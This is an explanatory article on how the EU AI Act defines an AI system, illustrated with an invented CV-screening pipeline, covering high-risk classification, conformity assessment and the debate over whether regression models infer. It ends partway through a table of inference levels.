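# The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, and why it moves auditing from single models to whole systems

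## What the AI Act regulates and what counts as an audit under it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. The Act is structured as product law. Before a company can sell certain kinds of AI in the Union, it must show that they meet a list of requirements, much as the maker of a medical device must. Public authorities can later inspect the product, order it off the market and fine the company. The Act also applies to companies based outside the Union if they sell there or if people there use their systems' output.

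The Act covers both AI systems and AI models. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An AI model is the trained or encoded part of the system that turns inputs into outputs, and a system normally has other parts as well. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law in 2021 that sorted AI by risk. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) later added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, but most of the Act's duties still apply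 to systems.

The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The newest ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second level is high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, which companies may sell and use if the systems meet the Act's strictest requirements. The third level carries transparency duties. For example, providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and must mark synthetic images and text as synthetic. Everything else, which is most AI, falls into the fourth level, where companies have few duties beyond a general one to support their staff's AI literacy.

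### A hiring pipeline, its provider and its deployer

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool for handling job applications. The tool has five parts:

1. A CV parser turns each uploaded document into fields such as job titles, dates and degrees.
2. A ranking model compares those fields with the vacancy and gives each applicant a score.
3. A cut-off rule, which a person wrote by hand, drops every applicant below a fixed score.
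4. A language model, bought in from another firm, writes a short summary of each remaining applicant.
5. A screen shows the scores and summaries to a recruiter, who decides whom to invite.

In this arrangement, which engineers call a pipeline, the output of one component is the input of the next. The example is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is the person or organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or first puts it to use under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. In this example, the provider is the software company. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, which here is the employer. An employer that builds the same tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer. The firm that provides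 the language model has separate duties under Chapter V, as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

A provider's obligations depend mostly on the system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as stated in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the promotional and sales material. A sales page that promises to find an employer's five best candidates is therefore legal evidence of the tool's intended purpose.

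The provider has to decide whether the tool is high-risk before it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. That requirement does not change what the system is for, so a recruiter at the end of the pipeline does not change the tool's class.

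### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1), one of the Act's routes to that status, if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must be required to undergo third-party assessment. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

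The other route depends on how a system is used. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex lists particular uses, and only those count under Article 6(2). The Commission can change the list only by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

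Hiring falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes it in *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*. The pipeline does both. Hiring is listed because such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, as the European Commission warns in *Employment*. The Commission's leading example of a high-risk hiring system, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters scores or a "top 5" list, is very close to the pipeline. Recruiters can override the tool, but the Commission still counts it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities.

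Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall within a listed use but pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work a human has already finished, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which in practice means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

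In the Commission's examples, a tool that only recognises information in CVs and organises it in a searchable database is exempt from the high-risk class, as is one that schedules interviews. By that reasoning, the pipeline's CV parser would be exempt if it were sold alone for filing CVs, but the ranking model clearly would not be. In the pipeline, however, the parser feeds the ranking model, and under the Commission's draft guidelines providers would assess such connected parts together.

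### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

None of the high-risk duties binds anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cobalt, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The dates now stand as follows:

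| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of generative systems that were already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

The delay happened mainly because many member states were late in setting up their authorities and the technical standards were not ready. If a provider follows these harmonised standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

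The amendment rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to the Act's central definitions, those of AI system, provider, deployer, intended purpose and conformity assessment. Anything written about those terms before July 2026 therefore still concerns the current wording.

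If a provider lawfully places a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could keep using an unassessed hiring tool well into the 2030s if its design doesn't change significantly, although software rarely stays unchanged for that long.

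### Conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Article 3 defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which cover areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The assessment takes one of two basic forms.

Under internal control, the provider carries out the three checks in *Annex VI* itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. These checks cover documents and processes. Annex VI doesn't require a new test of the running system, so the assessment depends heavily on which tests the provider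 has already run and documented.

The alternative involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to test, inspect and certify. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance.

Providers mostly cannot pick between the two. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, as the 2026 amendment partly rewrote it:

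- **Annex III, biometrics.** The provider may choose either form if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, which are a substitute that the Commission can issue. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. With most of the standards unfinished, a notified body is the likelier outcome for now.
- **Annex III, the other seven areas.** The provider uses internal control. Hiring belongs here.
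- **Annex I products.** The provider follows the procedure in the product law concerned, with the AI requirements folded into it. The presence of AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body where the product law allows self-assessment, but the manufacturer must then have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

So the software company in the example will assess its own hiring pipeline, with no outside review before the first sale. However, the Commission can move the seven areas to the notified-body procedure, in whole or in part, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

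### Audits, evaluations and benchmarks

Article 3 does not define "audit". In the broad sense, an audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, with recorded evidence and a conclusion. Both forms of conformity assessment fit that description, with the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 as the criteria. Some people reserve the word for independent examinations and would call internal control self-certification. That objection is fair, but it concerns who examines the system, and a provider ought to have to examine the same things as a notified body.

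People also use "audit" loosely to mean a benchmark or an evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For the ranking model, it might be a standard set of old applications, with a score for how closely the model's order agrees with that of experienced recruiters. An evaluation is any measurement of how a model or system behaves. For example, a tester might change only the applicant's name in a CV and see whether the score changes. Either result can be evidence in an audit, but someone still has to decide which requirement it bears on and what standard it must meet for this use, and then sign a conclusion. Article 3 of the Act defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose, so a model's high benchmark score is not enough to establish performance under the Act.

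An audit also needs a defined scope. In the hiring pipeline, the ranking model is the obvious part to examine, since it scores the applicants and a data scientist can test it on its own. But an applicant can also be rejected because the parser misread a date, someone set the cut-off at 70 when 60 would have been enough, the summary left out a qualification, or the recruiter reads only the top of the screen. Since hiring tools go through internal control, the provider sets the scope of the examination itself, and no notified body reviews that choice before the tool goes on sale. Does the provider have to examine only the ranking model, or everything from the CV to the decision?

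## How the definition is worded: autonomy, adaptiveness and the other elements

Whether the provider has to examine more than the ranking model depends partly on what an "AI system" is, because the high-risk duties attach to AI systems. Article 3(1) defines the term in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that sentence into seven elements:

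1. An AI system is "a machine-based system".
2. It is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".
4. It works "for explicit or implicit objectives".
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Those outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. The outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

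The fifth element, inference, does most of the work of separating AI from ordinary software. The other six are much easier to satisfy.

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on it. The Commission adopted the current guidelines on 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and considers a complete list of AI systems impossible. A provider that follows the guidelines can therefore cite them to an inspector, but a court may not accept that argument.

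### From a list of techniques to a description of behaviour

The European Commission's first draft of the definition, in its proposal of April 2021, was quite different. It defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from an annexed list and could generate outputs for objectives set by humans. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries. The first was machine learning, and the second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which reason from rules and facts that specialists have written down. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission could have updated the list by delegated act.

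A list like this is easy to apply, since developers know which techniques they used. But the last entry was so broad that a spreadsheet fitting a trend line to past hires would arguably have been an AI system. Commenting on the draft in a Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland was concerned that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. In another Council paper of the same title, from the same round, a commenter worried that the word "software" might exclude AI systems that consist purely of hardware.

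The member states agreed on a narrower text at the end of 2022. The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) deleted the annex and the Commission's power to amend it. Under this text, an AI system had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The 2021 draft had mentioned autonomy only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. However, a new recital counted logistic regression and Bayesian estimation as machine learning, so the definition still covered some of the statistical methods in the deleted annex.

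The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the definition no longer named techniques. It began with "a machine-based system" and followed the OECD's definition, as the National Law Review reported in *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*. A recital in the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), absent from the final Act, treated an entire larger system as a single AI system if it would not function without its AI component. Under that rule, the hiring pipeline would clearly have been one system, since the cut-off rule needs the ranking model's scores to work.

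The OECD then revised its own definition in November 2023, partly to bring it into line with the laws that the EU and others were drafting. The OECD gave a reason for each change:

- **Objectives** no longer had to be "human-defined". A large language model, for example, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback, and nobody programs them in explicitly.
- **"Content"** joined the list of outputs so that the definition clearly covered generative AI.
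- **"Physical"** replaced "real" as the opposite of "virtual", because virtual environments are real too.
- **Adaptiveness** came in to describe systems that go on changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

The final Act is very close to the revised OECD text, but it differs in one important way by requiring every AI system to have autonomy. The OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, which states that AI systems differ from one another in their levels of both. The EU moved autonomy into the main definition. It also kept the words "operate with varying levels", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think they described one system whose autonomy changes over time. The Commission's guidelines instead treat autonomy as a scale on which different systems sit at different points.

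### The building phase and the use phase

The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum in March 2024 to clarify the new wording. The European Commission cites it for the idea that an AI system's life has two main phases, building before deployment and use after it. The seven elements do not all have to be present throughout both phases, and an element can be present in only one of them.

Suppose the software company trains its ranking model on old applications, then freezes it before release, so that it learns only in the building phase. In the use phase the model is a fixed formula, and from the outside it could be hard to distinguish from one that a person wrote by hand. The hiring tool built around it is still an AI system. By contrast, the tool usually influences its environment only in the use phase, because its scores don't reach employers or affect applicants during development.

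Anyone checking whether the Act applies may therefore need to examine the development records as well as watch the finished product run. The Commission does not specify which elements may be missing from which phase, so there is some room for argument in unusual cases.

### Machine-based

The "machine" in "machine-based" includes both hardware and software, which resolves the 2021 concern about systems made purely of hardware. The European Commission lists processing units, memory, storage, networking units and input/output interfaces as hardware, and code, instructions, programs, operating systems and applications as software. It also includes quantum computers and even biological systems, provided that they can compute.

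In the hiring pipeline, the ranking model, servers, parser, cut-off rule and recruiter's screen are all machine-based, but the recruiter is not. A frozen model is also machine-based, as is a tool that runs only when someone presses a button. The "machine-based" element therefore excludes very little, but it counts against treating "AI system" as another name for the model, because most items on the Commission's list are not models. It does not determine which of those items belong to a particular system.

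### Autonomy

Recital 12 of the Act explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission treats this as a necessary condition, but one that excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A tool that needs a person to supply its input still has enough autonomy if it generates the output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it.

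A system can therefore be autonomous even if a person has to start it. If the hiring tool does nothing until a recruiter clicks "Rank applicants", the recruiter chooses the moment and the vacancy, but the tool still determines the order of the names. The tool is also autonomous if the recruiter makes the final decision, because being able to overrule a ranking is not the same as specifying it. Freezing the model doesn't remove autonomy either, because a frozen model still produces scores that no person specified.

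Any reasonable degree of independence is enough to meet the definition's autonomy requirement. The level of autonomy matters more once a system falls within the definition, and the Commission tells providers to consider it when they design human oversight. For example, a hiring tool that filters out applicants before anyone has seen them needs different safeguards from one that shows every applicant.

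The Commission's account is weaker on how autonomy relates to inference. The Commission says the two go "hand in hand" and that a system's capacity to infer is key to bringing about its autonomy. If that is right, almost anything that infers will also be autonomous, and the autonomy requirement adds little. The guidelines do not make clear whether the cut-off rule is autonomous. It rejects applicants without anyone intervening, which looks like independence, but a person fixed in advance which scores fail, which looks like exact specification. The answer would hardly matter for a rule sold alone, because a rule written entirely by a person does not meet the inference requirement anyway.

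### Adaptiveness

An adaptive system learns while in use, so the same input can later produce a different result. A CV that scored 68 in March might score 74 in October because the tool had learned from recruiters' choices. The word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional, as the European Commission confirms. A tool with a frozen model would score the CV 68 both times and still be an AI system.

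A condition that nothing has to meet is an odd thing to put in a definition, but it prevents a provider from arguing that its product falls outside the Act because it stopped learning on the day of release. The difference between frozen and adaptive tools also matters to an auditor, because the version of an adaptive tool that employers use in October may no longer behave like the version the provider tested in March. A frozen model avoids that problem, although the applicants and the other components can still change around it.

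### Objectives and intended purpose

An AI system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a cost function, a measure of output error that training is designed to minimise. An observer can deduce implicit objectives from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. These objectives may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Nearly every system meets this element of the definition, because a frozen model keeps the objectives it acquired in training, and a tool has the same objectives whether a person or a timer starts it.

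The European Commission's guidelines distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is externally oriented. In their example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Whether the assistant fulfils that purpose depends on its internal operation and also on the data it uses, the instructions for use and how the company fits it into a wider workflow.

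In a hiring tool, the ranking model's objective might be to reproduce the scores that experienced recruiters gave past applicants, while the tool's intended purpose is to help an employer find suitable people for a vacancy. The model could achieve its objective almost perfectly and the tool could still fail its purpose, for instance because the parser lost the dates from half the CVs or because the recruiters were biased. Testing the model against its objective would miss both faults. The Commission makes this distinction to explain a definition and does not prescribe any audit there, but the distinction bears directly on what a provider has to show about performance, because the Act ties performance to the intended purpose.

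### Outputs and their influence on an environment

The European Commission sorts outputs into four broad categories. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones. Content is new material such as text or images. A recommendation suggests an action, product or service, and one of the Commission's examples is a candidate to hire. A decision is a conclusion that takes effect without human intervention. The Act introduces these categories with "such as", so an output that fits none of them could still fall within the definition.

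The hiring pipeline produces all four kinds of output. The ranking model's score is a prediction, the language model's summary is content, and the ordered list on the screen is a recommendation. The Commission considers that recommendations become decisions if they are applied automatically. The cut-off rule therefore produces decisions, because it automatically removes applicants below the fixed score before the recruiter sees them. The same model contributes to a recommendation for one applicant and a decision for another, depending on a hand-written rule. Someone who examined only the model could not tell which of its scores would lead to decisions.

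The list of outputs is a weak way to tell AI from other software. The Commission calls the ability to generate such outputs fundamental to distinguishing AI systems, but it also accepts that software has made predictions for decades and that systems without AI can make recommendations. The remaining difference is one of degree, in that AI can handle more complex patterns and usually produces more nuanced results. The guidelines set no threshold for complexity or nuance.

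The requirement that outputs can influence an environment is even easier to meet. The environment can be physical, such as objects that a robot arm might move, or virtual, such as digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems. The CV parser meets this requirement even if no person looks at its output, because the fields it extracts change what the ranking model receives. A tool that has a frozen model, or that runs only when someone presses a button, meets it whenever its scores reach a screen or another program. In Parliament's 2023 recital, introducing new information into an environment was enough to influence it.

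### How data protection officers read the criteria

Many companies will ask their data protection officer whether a product is an AI system. CEDPO, a European confederation of data protection officers' associations, published a short guide for these officers, *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act*. In it, Bellon, Capel and colleagues (2025) go through the same seven elements and mostly agree with the Commission. They illustrate autonomy with ChatGPT, where a person types the input but nobody specifies the answer. They treat adaptiveness as an indicator, so a system without it can still qualify. They are franker than the Commission about objectives, which they think cannot distinguish an AI system from other algorithms.

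Bellon and colleagues' reading differs from the Commission's in a few places. In their list of criteria, a system "must have an influence on its environment", whereas the Act requires only that its outputs "can" have one. Taken literally, their wording would mean that the Act did not cover a hiring tool while recruiters ignored its scores. They probably do not intend this, since elsewhere in the guide they refer to an ability or potential to influence. But a compliance officer who copies the list into a checklist could still wrongly conclude that the Act does not cover such a tool.

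The guide is also broader on techniques. Its conclusion lists "statistical methods" alongside machine learning and logic-based approaches, much as the abandoned annex of 2021 did, while recital 12 of the Act lists only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Bellon and colleagues contrast AI with traditional software that follows predefined rules, but they omit the Commission's more specific exclusions, some of which cover simple statistical tools. They also refer to the guidelines as published on 6 February 2025, although the Commission had adopted its current text by the time their guide appeared in October. Both readings give the same answer for the hiring pipeline. A spreadsheet that predicts next month's applications from an average of past months is not an AI system under the Commission's reading, but an officer using the guide could conclude that it is.

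### Which elements exclude almost nothing

One way to see how little these elements exclude is to look for a hiring tool that would fail each of them.

| Element | A hiring tool that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | A paper form on which recruiters add up points |
| Autonomy | An on-screen form into which recruiters type every score themselves |
| Adaptiveness | None, because the element is optional |
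| Objectives | Hard to imagine, because an observer can deduce some goal from almost any tool |
| Outputs | Arguably, an archive that stores CVs and returns them unchanged |
| Influence on an environment | A tool whose output can reach no person and no other program |

The adaptiveness element doesn't exclude any systems. The requirements on machines, objectives, outputs and influence exclude almost nothing that a company would try to sell as software for choosing staff. The autonomy requirement excludes slightly more, but only tools in which people determine the results by hand.

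The European Commission treats ordinary spreadsheets, and databases that merely sort or filter, as basic data processing outside the definition because they do not infer. Inference is the only element missing in a harder case, a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. It runs on a machine, has an evident objective, and produces an order that can influence whom the employer invites. It arguably has some autonomy too, since nobody types that order in by hand.

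## Inference and the line between AI and ordinary software

Most disputes about the definition concern inference, the one element that a sorting spreadsheet lacks. Almost any software meets the other elements, so a company that wants to stay outside the Act's scope usually has to argue that its product doesn't infer. This matters a lot to banks and insurers because Annex III lists credit scoring, and many lenders score their customers with statistical formulas they have used for decades.

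### Two meanings of "infer"

Under recital 12 of the Act, the capability to infer covers both "the process of obtaining the outputs" and a capability to derive models or algorithms from data. According to the European Commission, the first happens mostly when a system is in use and the second mostly when it is being built. In the hiring pipeline, the ranking model obtains an output each time it turns a CV into a score. The provider's training software derived the model earlier, by adjusting the model's numbers until its scores came close to those recruiters had given past applicants.

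The Commission reads the Act's phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. The test is whether the developers used a technique that lets the system work out how to get from input to output, or whether a person wrote down every step. Machine learning engineers use "inference" only for running a trained model on new data. The Commission does not use that meaning because it would make the definition far too broad, since a payroll program also obtains outputs from inputs.

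Whether a product counts as an AI system can therefore depend on how it was made. Suppose two companies use hiring tools that give an applicant two points for each year of experience and five for a degree. At one company the head of recruitment chose those numbers, and at the other a program derived them from data on past hires. The tools would rank every applicant identically, but only the one whose numbers came from data could be an AI system.

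### Machine learning and encoded knowledge

Recital 12 names two families of technique that enable inference. One is machine learning, which the European Commission divides by how the system learns:

- **Supervised learning** uses examples that come with the right answer, such as emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam.
- **Unsupervised learning** looks for structure in data without labels, for instance by grouping chemical compounds to find possible new drugs.
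- **Self-supervised learning** takes its answers from the data itself. Language models learn this way, by predicting the next word or part of a word.
- **Reinforcement learning** works by trial and error, as when a robot arm earns a reward for grasping an object.

Deep learning is machine learning with layered neural networks, which can find the relevant features in raw data without an engineer picking them. The ranking model in the hiring pipeline was trained with supervised learning, using recruiters' scores.

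In the other family, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, people encode rules, facts and relationships, and the system draws conclusions from them about new cases. The Commission's examples include language software built on grammar and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which combined the encoded knowledge of several doctors with a patient's symptoms. A hiring tool of this type might store which nursing licences are valid in which countries and which wards count as intensive care, then work out that an applicant qualifies for a post, without learning anything from past hires.

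This family fits awkwardly with another part of recital 12, which excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People write the rules of an expert system too. Presumably the difference is that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, while ordinary software only carries out the rules it was given. But the Commission gives no way of telling how much combining makes a system AI. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, criticizes the guidelines for repeating and magnifying this contradiction.

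German banks and insurers draw the line differently from the Commission. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), they treat classical expert systems in health insurance as ordinary software because the same rules always give the same result. By that reasoning, the medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI would also be ordinary software.

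### The four exclusions

The European Commission accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but still fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. It describes four groups of excluded systems.

Systems that aid mathematical optimisation help an established calculation run faster or more efficiently. For example, a machine learning model can approximate what happens inside clouds so that a physics-based weather forecast takes less computing. Similarly, a satellite operator can predict network traffic in order to allocate power and bandwidth. Such systems may adjust themselves, but the adjustments improve their computing performance without changing their decision-making model.

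Basic data processing means carrying out fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month and a dashboard that shows total sales and trends without recommending what to promote.

Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax method. The program looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, rates the resulting positions with a formula, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. It does not need to learn from past games.

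Simple prediction systems mostly use an average as their forecast. A program might predict tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean, or a shop's sales from its usual daily total. Analysts often use such forecasts as a baseline to judge whether a more advanced model is worth using.

Most of these exclusions are easy to accept, since few people would want a sales dashboard to undergo a conformity assessment. The Commission's reasons for them are harder to defend.

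### Contradictions within the guidelines

The European Commission excludes the chess program partly because it doesn't learn from data, but logic- and knowledge-based systems, which count as AI, don't have to learn from data either. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques in that family, and minimax is a search method. It includes sorting among the operations by which knowledge-based systems "reason", but treats a database that sorts its records as basic data processing. It gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

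Paragraph 49 of the guidelines raises a different problem because it classifies systems by how well they perform rather than how they work. It excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission doesn't define such a rule. Read literally, the paragraph would exempt a neural network that ranked applicants no better than a simple average would, so a provider would have fewer duties because its product was poor. The Commission's examples are all trivial forecasts, so it probably meant to exclude only systems of that kind.

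The Commission also suggests that long use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a technique's age should be irrelevant. That seems right, because if age mattered, the early medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI would have a good claim to be exempt.

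### Does paragraph 42 exclude regression?

Paragraph 42 contains the ambiguity with the largest practical effect. It excludes from the definition any system that improves mathematical optimisation, or that accelerates and approximates "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Logistic regression turns a sum of that kind into a probability. A very small hiring model might look like this:

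z = −3 + 0.4 × (years of experience) + 1.2 × (1 if the applicant has a degree, otherwise 0)

probability of a good hire = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with five years of experience and a degree, z is 0.2 and the probability is about 55%. A person chose the two inputs and the form of the equation. The numbers −3, 0.4 and 1.2 came from fitting the equation to past hires. The dispute is over whether finding those numbers counts as deriving a model from data.

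Many readers take paragraph 42 to exclude regression altogether. The German Banking Industry Committee describes regression methods as explicitly out of scope. Bertuzzi's summary for the news service MLex, *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025), did the same when the guidelines first came out. Two client notes, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) and Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, stay close to the Commission's own wording, so a bank reading them would still have to work out what the wording means.

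Others think the paragraph covers only tools that speed up the fitting of a regression, not the resulting models. Villalobos-Quesada takes this view in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a 2026 paper from Leiden University Medical Centre. The ICCL reaches a similar conclusion from paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computing performance with adjusting its decision-making model. The ICCL argues that if a public body uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for benefits, the regression shapes the decision itself and is within scope.

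The narrower reading fits the wording better, because a credit score uses regression but doesn't accelerate or approximate it. But the history of the text supports the broader reading. The day before the guidelines were published, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Commission departments were delaying them over a disagreement about logistic regression in credit scoring. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, claims some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower definition of AI, but still considers the status of long-established statistical models open to interpretation.

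Even if the Commission meant to exclude regression, its reason is hard to reconcile with the Act. Paragraph 42 says the models in question "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. The technical boundary is also hard to justify. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025), another law-firm blog post, from Technology's Legal Edge, calls it arbitrary to exclude regression but include neural networks that do essentially the same thing on a larger scale. A single-neuron network can be a logistic regression.

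### The case that banks and insurers make

The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) gives the most detailed argument for excluding regression from the definition. It concerns generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression and which insurers use to set prices. The actuaries argue that these models fail three elements of the definition: they lack autonomy because experts specify the whole equation, they lack adaptiveness because they don't change between updates, and they don't infer in the required sense because anyone can trace how they reached a result.

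The argument about adaptiveness fails because the Act makes that element optional. The argument about traceability is also weak, because neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 exempts a system for being easy to explain. Like ordinary software, a frozen neural network doesn't change between updates and can give the same output every time for the same input.

The claim that experts specify the whole equation is only partly true. The actuaries' example is a formula for the expected number of motor claims. It gives the driver's age a weight of −0.025, so a driver ten years older than another would have about 22% fewer expected claims. Experts decide to include age in the formula, but a real insurer would get the size of its effect from claims data. The actuaries label the figure an "estimate".

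Their policy argument is stronger. Insurers already have to document and validate these models under financial law, so the AI Act would add a second set of rules. And if a transparent formula carried the same duties as a neural network, insurers would have less reason to prefer the formula. The European Central Bank (2026) argued similarly in a March opinion that generalised linear models lack the "black-box" character that the Act's strict duties address. It asked legislators to exclude them from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring.

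That is a request to change or clarify the high-risk rules, which would hardly be necessary if the definition already excluded regression. AFME, the large banks' association, asks in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) for static logistic regression to be excluded from the definition or, failing that, not to be classed as high-risk. ABBL, which represents Luxembourg's bankers, called the definition a major source of uncertainty when the EU was preparing to amend the Act, but the July 2026 amendment did not change the definition.

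Less is known about the views of national authorities. The German actuaries report that BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, favours a narrower and more pragmatic definition. The German Banking Industry Committee refers to "interpretative difficulties" at some national supervisors, without naming them. In April 2026 the committee said there were signs that the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods.

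The Commission may already have gone further than that in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. According to AFME, the draft discusses whether a tool that calculates grades as a weighted average qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk class. A tool needs that exemption only if it is an AI system. AFME objects that such a calculator does not infer anything. If a person set the weights, AFME is right under the Commission's own account of basic data processing.

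### Two similar scorecards with different amounts of inference

Regression models differ in how much a person decides when building them. In *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), the consultancy Advisense considers logistic regression with hand-picked variables probably outside the definition, and contrasts it with models that select their variables automatically.

Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, written with Tabea Naeven at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, turns this idea into a scale with five levels. Each level gives data more influence over how a system gets from input to output. The scale covers machine learning and statistics but not knowledge-based systems. Applied to hiring tools, it looks like this:

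| Level | What the data determine | Example | Enough inference for the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A cut-off that a person wrote | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Regression on criteria that a recruiter chose | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression that picks its criteria from a list | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rules | A decision tree built from past hires | Yes |
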